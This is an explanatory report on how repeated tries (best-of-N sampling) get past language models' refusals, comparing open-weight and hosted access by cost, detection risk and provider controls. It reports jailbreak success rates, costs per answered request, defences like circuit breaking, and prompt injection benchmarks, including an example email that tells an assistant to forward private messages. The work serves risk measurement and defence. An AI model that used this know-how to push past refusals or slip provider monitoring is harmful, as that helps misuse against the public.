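# How open weights and hosted access change the cost of repeated tries at misusing an AI model

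## What is resampling, and why does its cost depend on access to the model?

Large language models are programs that write text in reply to a request. Their developers train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as building weapons or breaking into computer systems, but the models do not always refuse. A model that refuses a harmful request 99.9% of the time will still answer it about once in every 1,000 tries. A try here means one request sent to a model and the one answer it returns. Resampling means sending the same request again, word for word or varied, to get a different answer.

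How much danger this creates depends on the cost of further tries, which depends on how the user reaches the model. Some models have open weights, meaning anyone can download the numerical parameters that determine the model's behaviour, run the model on their own machines and alter it. Other models are available only as a hosted service, where every request passes through the provider's computers and the provider can read it, block it or close the account behind it.

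### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token at random according to them. This random pick is called sampling. The model then repeats the calculation with the new token added to the text, so one unlikely pick near the start can change the direction of the whole answer.

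A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. If a token has score z, the software gives it a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one, which engineers call greedy decoding. At any temperature above zero, every token has some chance of being picked, unless the software also excludes the least likely ones. Commercial chat services such as ChatGPT and Claude sample randomly by default, according to *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of refusal behaviour.

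A hosted model can give different outputs to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation mainly to server load. A server processes requests in batches whose size varies with load. The batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers, which changes the rounding errors and occasionally makes a different token the most likely one.

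This randomness can change whether a model refuses a particular request while barely changing its average refusal rate. *SORRY-Bench* found that average refusal rates were nearly the same under random sampling and greedy decoding. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models 20 times each at various temperatures. Depending on the model, the decision to refuse or answer varied across the 20 runs for between 18% and 28% of the requests. The two results are compatible because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Some of the changes Larsen found were only between a refusal and a hedged, partial answer. Counting partial answers as refusals reduced the average share of requests with varying outcomes from 24.9% to 11.4%.

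### What refusal training changes

Refusal training usually has two stages. Developers first give the model example answers to imitate. They then have it produce its own answers, score them, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI long scored answers on whether the model had correctly complied or refused, given the user's apparent intent. The researchers found the result brittle. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting pyrotechnics when the wording was neutral, but refused when slightly more suspicious wording asked for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to scoring the answer itself, multiplying a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so that a plainly unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is.

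Both methods move probability away from harmful answers, but neither reduces it to exactly zero. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use "elicitation probability" for the chance that an answer sampled for one fixed request shows a given behaviour. They found many requests with an elicitation probability above zero but below 1%. A test that samples a single answer will nearly always record such a request as refused.

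In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, repeating each request 10,000 times per model with the same wording. They used no jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give help it was trained to refuse. Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, answered 0.3% of the requests harmfully when it gave one greedy answer to each, and 17.9% harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples.

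Any such figure depends on what counts as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check only looked for common refusal phrases. The rate was 50% when another model graded the content of the answers, and 42% in an informal reading by hand. Checking only for refusal phrases counts incoherent answers as successes, even though they are useless.

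### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Let p be the probability that one try succeeds, and suppose that the tries are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. A single try fails with probability 1 − p, and N tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success in N tries is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 1/1,000, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 tries, 50% after 693, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. The chance grows almost in proportion to the number of tries at first, then levels off. For any small p, a user needs about 3/p tries for a 95% chance of at least one success.

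If each try succeeds with probability p, the average number of tries up to and including the first success is 1/p. To see why, call that average E. The user always makes one try, and with probability 1 − p that try fails and the user is back at the start, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. If each try costs c, one success costs c/p on average. At one cent a try and p = 1/1,000, that is $10.

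The average number of successes is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The model will produce one harmful answer a day on average, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, because some days have two or more and others have none.

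The average cost of a success is c/p, so a developer who trains p down to a tenth of its value raises that cost as much as a provider who makes each try ten times as expensive. A refusal rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard misuse is. A success costs $1 on average with a model that refuses 99.9% of the time at a tenth of a cent per try, but $100 with one that refuses only 99% of the time at a dollar per try.

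In practice, rewording a request changes p, and Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewrites could shift it by several orders of magnitude. The value also differs from one request to the next, which is why *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats it as unknown. Researchers therefore report results for a whole set of requests as the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), the share of harmful requests answered at least once within N tries. Tries also may not be independent, because a hosted provider may react to early ones in a way that changes the odds of later ones or prevents them.

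Larsen's study shows how much an estimate of 1/p depends on the choice of requests. The median expected number of tries to the first full answer was just 2, but he could calculate this number only where a model had fully answered a request at least once in the 20 runs. The median therefore leaves out requests that were refused all 20 times but might succeed, for example, once in a thousand tries. The requests that the models answered least consistently were largely about copyrighted text, where the harm is modest and the rules are unclear.

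A misuse project, meaning a person's whole effort to cause a harm, may need many answered requests. If it needs m of them, each with the same p, and the user first spends F on setup, the average total cost is F + mc/p.

### Four parts of the cost

Money is only one part of what a try costs.

- **Price** is what the user pays for each answer, whether as a provider's fee or as electricity and machine time.
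- **Delay** is the time each try takes, including any wait that a provider's rate limit imposes. Someone also has to find the one useful answer among a thousand. A person who reads them all spends time, and a person who has another model sort them pays for a second set of answers.
- **Risk of being noticed** is the chance that a try leads someone to block the user, close the account or report it.
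- **One-off preparation** covers whatever the user must do before the first try, such as buying hardware or opening accounts.

Each try adds to the total price and delay, and a user with more machines can trade one for the other. The chance of being noticed at least once grows with the number of tries in the same way as the chance of succeeding at least once. If each try has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the user noticed, and the user isn't blocked before the thousandth try, the chance of being noticed by then is 63%.

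Preparation does not grow with N, so the amount per try falls as N rises. Preparation can also change p, the chance that a try succeeds. Safeguard removal, which means altering a model's weights so that it no longer refuses, is done once. Nearly every try then succeeds, so resampling adds little. A universal jailbreak, which is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain, has a similar effect on a hosted model until the provider blocks it.

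### Kinds of access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, sets out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to those published with their data and code. Four arrangements cover most of the cases that matter for the cost of a try, and they appear here in order of increasing provider control.

| Kind of access | Who sees the request | Who can stop it | Can access be withdrawn? |
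|---|---|---|---|
| Weights run privately | The user alone | Nobody else | No |
| Open weights rented from a third-party host | The host | The host | By that host, though the weights remain available elsewhere |
| Ordinary hosted service | The provider | The provider | Yes, from an account |
| Hosted service behind identity checks | The provider, who also knows who the user is | The provider | Yes, from a person |

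A person who runs an open-weight model privately can try again without anyone's permission. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model's developer does not see its use by default, wherever it runs. Developers sometimes publish a content filter with the weights, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes such external safeguards as trivial to disable. The developer also cannot recall the model. Download sites can remove the files, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier for casual users, but existing copies still work and motivated people can share them.

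Hardware is the main remaining obstacle. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run. It argues that this concentrates the misuse risk from those models among well-resourced actors. Renting general-purpose cloud machines makes the hardware easier to get and gives up only a little privacy. The cloud company can close the account, but it doesn't need to know which model is running to sell machine time, and the user can take the weights to a competitor.

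Dedicated hosts such as Amazon Bedrock and Together run the model for the user, so they receive every request and know which model answers it. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with such hosts. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) describes platforms such as OpenRouter, which offer many services through one interface and pass requests on to different companies. Providers in this market limit request rates and total use. People do not always pay the listed price, and the same study catalogued 513 open-source projects that exploit free access to 64 services. If a host bans a user, the user may still find the same model on another host or download its weights.

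The provider of a closed model on an ordinary hosted service has far more ways to intervene. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list monitoring, rate limits, revoking access, updating safeguards and discontinuing the model, and note that a developer loses all of these over any copy that someone downloads. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that developers' policies let them punish violations by limiting a user's queries or banning the account.

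Providers differ in what they record. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the documentation of four large providers as of May 2026. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but some customers can have their content left out of the logs or not retained. Google's Vertex AI has a standard retention period of 90 days. Ansari found rate limits and output filters in commercial use, and judged that the controls he surveyed work only against users of low to medium capability.

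A provider cannot tell from an account name who is behind it, and a banned user may be able to open another account. An identity check requires users to prove who they are before they get access, so that a ban applies to the person. Ansari distinguishes the account authentication that all four providers use from the full customer verification that banks carry out. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to collect identity documents and biometric data, but only in defined circumstances. Toh and Jain would go further, reserving the most capable systems for vetted organisations and recording every use. Regulators would administer this scheme, which would rule out publishing the weights of those systems.

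Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Arguments about it depend in part on which of the four costs each kind of access changes, and by how much.

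## How often did repeated tries get past refusals in experiments?

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured how often commercial models answer harmful requests when someone keeps asking. Best-of-N means making up to N tries at a request and keeping the first that succeeds. The researchers tried each of 159 requests up to 10,000 times, making small random changes to how it was written each time. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 89% of the requests at least once, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 78%. When given each request once, unchanged, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered one of them (0.6%).

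### Design and results

The 159 requests came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing refusals. Hughes and colleagues used only those that ask directly for harmful help. They left out requests for copyrighted text, which accounted for much of the inconsistency in Larsen's study. After the random changes, a person could still read each request and recognise its intent.

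After each try, a separate copy of GPT-4o graded the answer. The researchers stopped trying a request once the grader judged an answer harmful, or after 10,000 tries. A grader that is wrong once in a thousand answers would produce many false successes over runs that long, so the researchers filtered out common errors, such as answers that merely restated the request, and then read every flagged answer themselves.

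Hughes and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if the information was incomplete. They describe most of the successes as comprehensive, but the 89% figure can include answers that fall short of usable instructions. Checking answers by hand also lowered some figures. If a run had stopped at an answer that the researchers later rejected, the request counted as a failure, although further tries might have succeeded. They attribute an apparent ceiling in the results for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 to this.

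The table shows the attack success rate on the six hosted models, averaged over 100 simulated runs. The researchers built these runs by resampling the recorded successes and failures.

| Model | 50 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 54% | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58% | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34% | 41% | 63% | 78% |
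| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12% | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 11% | 30% | 50% |

Within 100 tries, the Claude and GPT models had answered 53% to 71% of the requests they would answer within 10,000. The share was only 22% to 30% for the two Gemini models, so a test that stopped at 100 tries would have missed most of the requests that a persistent user could get them to answer. The curves of success against number of tries were regular enough for the researchers to fit a power law and forecast later results from earlier ones.

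Requests that were hard to get answered on one model tended to be hard on the others too. Rank correlations across models were typically 0.6 to 0.8, although the number of tries a given request needed often differed by orders of magnitude between models.

The method also worked on requests in images and speech, with up to 7,200 tries each. Success rates ranged from 25% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 88% on Claude 3 Opus for images, and from 59% to 87% across four models for speech. Images worked less well than text on the same model. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 56% for images and 87% for text after the same number of tries. In the version presented at the NeurIPS conference, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) add that the method works on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

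### What the $9 covers

Hughes and colleagues report that 100 tries per request on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests. The exact sum in their appendix is $8.66, which covers the fees for both the model under test and the GPT-4o grader. It appears to be the total for all 159 requests, because if it covered only one, each try would have cost almost nine cents, far more than a short exchange with GPT-4o. If it is the total, each answered request cost about 11 cents.

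The first 100 tries probably cost more than that. In every row but one of the appendix table, the total cost is exactly proportional to the number of tries, so 10,000 tries cost $866, 100 times as much as 100 tries. But the researchers stopped retrying a request once it succeeded, so early rounds involved many more requests than late ones and should have cost more. The researchers seem to have divided the cost of the whole run evenly among the rounds. If so, the success rates in the table imply that the first 100 rounds contained about 3.5% of all the tries on GPT-4o, instead of 1%. Those rounds would then have cost about $30, or just under 40 cents for each answered request.

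The totals for the full runs don't have this problem, and come to about $2 per answered request on GPT-4o mini, $6 on GPT-4o, $11 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $43 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. For the cheapest models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the grader used to identify useful answers accounted for 95% of the cost. These figures exclude the researchers' time reading flagged answers and any cost of losing an account.

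### Repetition, rewording and temperature

Success could have come from the model's random sampling or from the changes to the request. To separate the two, the researchers also sent every request 500 times unchanged, at a temperature of 1. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 24% of requests succeeded within 500 tries when they were varied, 3.5 times the rate when they were unchanged.

The paper seems to contain an error in its figures for the other two models in this comparison. After 500 varied tries, the main text gives success rates of 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the cost table gives 66% for GPT-4o and 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the main text swaps the two names, varying the tries multiplied the success rate by 22 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 3.5 on GPT-4o. Repeating requests unchanged would then have succeeded on about 3% of them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and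 19% on GPT-4o.

At a temperature of zero, repeating the same request 500 times gained almost nothing on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. Varying the request still worked well. Lowering the temperature from 1 to zero reduced the success of varied requests after 10,000 tries by only 0.7% on Claude 3 Opus. The largest drop was 27.7%, on Gemini 1.5 Pro. If that figure is in percentage points, it is more than half of that model's 50% success rate. A provider that fixed the temperature at zero would therefore remove most of the benefit of repeating the same request, but on most models little of the benefit of varying it.

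A prompt that had worked once usually failed when the researchers sent it again. They resampled each successful prompt 100 times, and the results section reports that it worked on average 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for speech. The introduction gives about 20%, which looks like a loose average over all three. A table caption gives 32% for text at a temperature of 1 and 47% at zero, but the six models' figures in that table average 29% and 33%, so 30% for text is about right. The rates ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At a temperature of zero, a prompt tended to work either nearly always or nearly never.

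Hughes and colleagues found no clear relationship between the changes that worked and the content of the request, so a success did not give them a universal jailbreak to reuse on the next request. Someone whose misuse project needs 50 answers would have to run a separate search for each one.

Best-of-N needed far fewer tries when combined with a reusable jailbreak. One such jailbreak succeeded on only 6.3% of requests when used alone against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding it to best-of-N cut the number of tries per request needed to reach a 74% success rate from 6,000 to 218.

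### The defences in the study

Two of the systems in the study had defences beyond ordinary refusal training. One was a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking, a training method meant to interrupt a model as it begins to produce harmful content. It answered 52% of the requests within 10,000 tries, compared with 94% for a similar Llama model without the defence. The other was Cygnet, a model from the security company Gray Swan that combines circuit breaking with undisclosed defences. At first, it answered 5% of the requests within 6,000 tries. After the researchers adapted the instructions sent with each request, the rate rose to 67%, though a figure caption in the paper gives 86%. In 90% of the Cygnet answers that the grader flagged, the defence was triggered, but the researchers found that the model had already given harmful information.

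The study tested defences built into a model or wrapped closely around it, but not the actions a provider can take against a customer. A full run could involve up to 1.59 million tries on one model, and Hughes and colleagues report no bans or suspensions. They were not ordinary customers of Anthropic, which employed three of them and supplied computing credits. They also switched off the optional safety filter on Google's Gemini models, reasoning that someone intent on misuse would do the same. That is a fair assumption, but it does not apply to filters that users cannot switch off. The success rates are best read as a measure of how well refusals hold up when nothing else limits the number of tries, which is the normal situation for someone running the weights in private.

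### Later measurements of direct misuse

The hosted models in the main tests date from 2024. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the original method on three small open-weight models. Only 4% to 17% of single tries worked, but the method succeeded on 62% to 92% of requests within 100 tries. In the same paper, a defence that stopped 99.8% of single tries by a stronger method still failed on 12 of 100 requests.

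Repeating a request unchanged can get past a weak model's refusals. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Llama 2 answered none of 50 unchanged requests when each was tried once, but the success rate rose to 50% with 100 tries at each. The same study shows why a success rate means little without the number of tries. On another small model, one jailbreak led a second by 32 percentage points, but trailed it by 50 points after the researchers changed how many answers each could draw and how one of them searched.

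Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which accompanied the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes one model released with two levels of safeguards. In the main test of direct misuse, Anthropic gave the model harmful requests in seven languages. The model gave no harmful help in 94.7% of its answers through the programming interface and 99.5% on the Claude.ai website, where Anthropic adds its own safety instructions. Neither figure includes the effect of the real-time safeguards that Anthropic runs in production. The grading was deliberately strict and flagged many answers that discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. The 5.3% failure rate through the programming interface is therefore not comparable with the 0.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

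In another test in the card, Anthropic ran 61 malicious programming requests ten times each, without its additional safeguards, and the model refused in 90.3% of the runs. It did not refuse in the other 59 or so of the 610 runs. The average doesn't show what share of the requests got through at least once in ten tries. That share would be 10% (six requests) if those 59 runs were concentrated on as few requests as possible, 97% if they were spread as widely as possible, and about 64% if every try had the same chance of getting through.

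Outside testers got little help with cyberattacks from Fable 5.1 when its production safeguards were on. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests without getting a working end-to-end exploit from the model alone, and it found no universal jailbreak. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve good or bad purposes. The attacker got useful information for none of the harmful questions and two of the others. These results suggest that a current hosted service resists misuse far better than the 2024 figures imply, at least in this domain. However, the totals cover many different tasks and approaches instead of repeated tries at one request, so they are not success rates at N.

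Later tries may also add fewer successes when each one builds on the last. In tests on Claude Fable 5, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that just over half of one automated method's successes came at its first step, and that new successes had dropped sharply by the third.

### Prompt injection

Many published figures for 1, 10 and 100 tries measure prompt injection. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something a model reads while working for its user, such as an email or a web page. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text telling an AI assistant to forward the user's private messages. The user is the victim, so closing the user's account would not stop the attacker. The attacker can also make more tries with little effort by sending the same email to a thousand inboxes.

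The most widely circulated figure comes from an update to the International AI Safety Report. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers with ten tries succeed about half the time. Its highlights describe this as bypassing safeguards, which a reader could easily take to mean direct misuse, but the underlying chart shows prompt injection success within ten tries, as developers reported it for models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The success rate fell over that period. The data came from a public competition run by Gray Swan. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou) reports that participants eventually broke every AI agent in the competition, with about one violation for every 25 chats.

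Later figures vary widely with the model and the test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for that model, and VentureBeat reports Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.6. The remaining rows come from the Fable 5.1 system card.

| Model and setting | 1 try | 10 tries | Most tries reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% at 100 | The Decoder |
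| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer, safeguards off | 17.8% | not given | 78.6% at 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 benchmark | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% at 15 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 benchmark | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% at 15 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 benchmark | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% at 15 | Anthropic |

The drop from 33.6% to 0.7% at ten tries reflects differences between the tests as well as progress. The 2026 benchmark uses a fixed set of 1,804 attacks from earlier competitions, which can make a model look safer than it would be against an attacker who adapts. Comparisons within that benchmark are more reliable. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate among other developers' models, 9.2% at 15 tries, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

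The Opus 4.5 row also shows that the chance of success varied between tries. If each try had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 tries would succeed more than 99% of the time, well above the 63% that Gray Swan measured.

Some developers don't publish results for repeated tries. VentureBeat compared safety documents from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave prompt injection results at 1, 10 and 100 tries on one benchmark, and at 1 and 200 in other tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score. Google published no prompt injection test for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta published a test but no results for repeated tries.

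Anthropic's tests show that a safeguard can stop most single tries but still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 programming scenarios and then ran it 200 times on each. Without detectors for injected instructions, 57% of the tries against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 38 of the 40 scenarios. With the detectors on, only 13% of tries succeeded, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

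Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because a real attacker could not train on the target in advance and would risk detection with each further attempt. Without the detectors, all the successes came from Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that the service uses for some requests when a filter blocks Fable 5.1 from answering. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

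## Why does success keep rising with more tries, and can it be forecast?

Success keeps rising because a model answers some harmful requests far more readily than others. Repeated tries soon succeed on the easy requests, then more slowly on the harder ones. In the best-of-N experiment, GPT-4o answered 49% of the requests within 100 tries and 74% within 1,000. If every request had the same chance p of being answered on each try, the share still unanswered after N tries would be (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. To match the 49% result, p would have to be about 0.7%, and GPT-4o would then have answered more than 99.8% of the requests within 1,000 tries.

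Hughes and colleagues found that a power law describes this slower rise:

−log(ASR@N) = aN^(−b)

The logarithm is natural, and the constants a and b come from fitting the formula to each model's results. The left-hand side is zero when the model has answered every request, and larger when it has answered fewer. Each tenfold increase in N multiplies the left-hand side by the same factor, 10^(−b). For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, success rates of 41%, 63% and 78% after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tries give left-hand sides of 0.89, 0.46 and 0.25, so each tenfold increase cut the value roughly in half. The exponent b was similar for many of the models, while a varied much more.

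### Why the average improves so slowly

The same pattern appears when language models make repeated tries at mathematics and programming problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) seeks to explain it by reanalysing the best-of-N study's data one request at a time, along with results from small open models on 128 mathematics problems. Several of the researchers worked on both papers. They found that the failure rate for any single request fell exponentially with more tries, and that the power law appeared only in the average over many requests.

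An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a list has four equal groups of requests, with success rates per try of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The success rate for the whole list is 19% after 10 tries, 43% after 100, 68% after 1,000 and 91% after 10,000. After each tenfold increase, nearly all the requests in one more group have succeeded, along with some in the next. Once only the hardest group is left, the failure rate falls exponentially with further tries.

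A power law can therefore continue indefinitely only if there are always harder requests. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of requests is proportional to p^(b−1) close to p = 0, where p is a request's chance of being answered on a single try. This is because after N tries, the model has probably answered the requests with p well above 1/N, and probably not those with p well below it, so the unanswered share is roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. With that density, this share is proportional to N^(−b).

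This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the best-of-N data, with success rising faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request to this model had succeeded within the permitted number of tries, so none was hard enough to slow the curve.

### A formula for the whole curve

To calculate a success rate for a particular N, researchers need to assume a distribution for p. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* uses the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

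p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1)

for p between 0 and 1. Its average is α/(α + β). The smaller α is, the more heavily the distribution concentrates near p = 0.

The derivation takes three steps.

1. A request with success chance p is still unanswered after N tries with probability (1 − p)^N.
2. Averaging over all requests means multiplying this by the density and integrating over p. The factor (1 − p)^N combines with (1 − p)^(β−1), so the integral has the same form as before, with β + N in place of β.
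3. The solution uses the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole:

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N)]

For large N, the second bracket approaches N^(−α), which leaves

1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α).

When the success rate is close to 100%, −log(ASR) nearly equals 1 − ASR, so this is the power law that Hughes and colleagues found, with b = α. A tenfold increase in N multiplies the unanswered share by 10^(−α), so the share falls slowly when α is small, although one passage in the paper states the opposite.

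The paper's simulations use α = 0.4 and β = 4, which give an average p of 9%. The table compares this case with a list where every request has a p of 9% and with an invented second jailbreak method that has α = 0.2 and β = 0.8.

| Tries | Every p is 9% | α = 0.4, β = 4 | α = 0.2, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 20% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% | 46% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% | 66% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 89% | 78% |
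| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 96% | 86% |

A single-try test would give the first two lists the same score. After 100 tries, almost every request on the list with equal chances has been answered, but about a quarter of those on the list with unequal chances have not. For a given average p, unequal difficulty makes a model more resistant to a persistent user. How much that helps depends on whether the unanswered requests are the most dangerous ones or trivial ones, which the overall success rate doesn't show.

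The hardest requests also account for most of the cost. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the model answers half of the requests within 18 tries, but reaching 95% takes up to about 6,600 tries per request, and 99% up to about 370,000. At one cent a try, that means spending up to 18 cents, $66 or $3,700 per request. The average number of tries to a success is infinite for any α of 1 or less, because 1/p grows so quickly as p nears zero. A real list has a finite average, but a few very hard requests can make up most of it. The formula c/p still gives the expected cost of any one request whose p is known, but a median describes a whole list better than an average.

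A user doesn't know p in advance, and each failure is evidence that the request is hard. After n failures, the chance that the next try succeeds is α/(α + β + n). In the example, this chance falls from 9% on the first try to 0.4% after 100 failures and 0.04% after 1,000. A user who has failed many times therefore has good reason to give up or change approach, even though p for that request has not changed.

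The last column of the table shows how two methods can change places in the ranking as tries increase. The invented method succeeds more than twice as often on the first try, but falls behind somewhere between 10 and 100 tries because its α is smaller. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk* reports a real case on GPT-4.1 mini. Random changes to the text did worse on the first try than a model trained to produce jailbreaks, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained model on 75%. A developer who tested only single tries would have underestimated the threat from random changes relative to the trained model.

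### Forecasts from fewer tries

Running 10,000 tries on every request is expensive, so testers want to predict the result from a shorter run. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to the first 1,000 tries and extended it to 10,000. For text, the forecasts missed the measured success rate by 4.4 percentage points on average. Forecasts for 7,200 tries missed by 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for speech. They were consistently too low for models with high final success rates.

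*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* introduces a method called SABER that can work from 100 tries per request. It counts how many of the tries at each request succeeded and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. It then scales up from the success rate measured after n tries:

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Across 12 combinations of jailbreak method, model and grader, SABER's forecasts for 1,000 tries missed by 1.66 points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. The baseline takes each request's observed success rate as its true p, so it predicts that a request that failed 100 times out of 100 will never succeed. For random text changes on GPT-4.1 mini, the baseline predicted 77% and SABER 89%, while the measured rate was 93%.

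Nine of SABER's 12 forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact. The largest error was an underestimate of six points. Both SABER and the power-law fits therefore tend to understate what a persistent user could achieve, which is more dangerous in a safety test than overstating it.

The same formula can estimate how many tries a given success rate requires. Using 200 tries per request, the researchers predicted that three of the combinations would reach a 95% success rate after 466, 382 and 197 tries. They actually took 484, 320 and 223.

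A hosted provider could make this kind of forecast from its own logs, in which some requests have many more tries than others. In a simulation of such uneven data, with an average of 50 tries per request, SABER's forecasts for 200 tries on GPT-4.1 mini were 7 to 15 points more accurate than the baseline's. SABER also stayed fairly accurate with fewer requests, as cutting the list from 159 to 40 raised its average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

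Schaeffer and colleagues had already used a similar approach, fitting a distribution to p instead of fitting a line to the success curve. On artificial data with a known exponent, this cut the relative error in the estimated exponent about tenfold. Their method also handles requests with no successes so far by treating p as somewhere below the smallest rate the test could detect.

These forecasts apply only to the conditions tested. A different model, jailbreak method, grader or list of requests can change α and β. The tests used public benchmark requests, which may be easier or harder than those in a real misuse project.

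### The dispute over the curve's shape

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that success does not follow a power law. The study tested five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on up to 400 harmful requests. Most experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent a request inside the model, which requires access to the weights. A smaller test that changed letters in the request gave results with the same structure.

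If the unanswered share follows a power law, the exponent, which measures how steeply that share falls, should settle at a constant. Biroli found that it rose from about 0.1 at two tries to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 tries, with no sign of levelling off. The proposed explanation is that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across requests. This distribution contains fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so success eventually rises faster than the Beta formula predicts.

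Biroli tested this by fitting both distributions to results from up to 100 variations of each request, then forecasting the results for 10,000. On two models, the bell curve's forecasts of the unanswered share were off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta distribution. The bell curve remained more accurate with stricter graders.

This is good evidence against a constant exponent on these models, but the practical difference was small on at least the smaller of the two. There, the forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 tries and separated only when the unanswered share had fallen below 0.1%, which is less than one request on a list of 400. The forecast used 30,000 answers per request (300 to each of the 100 variations) to predict the outcome of 10,000 tries, so it tests the curve's shape but doesn't reduce the number of answers needed.

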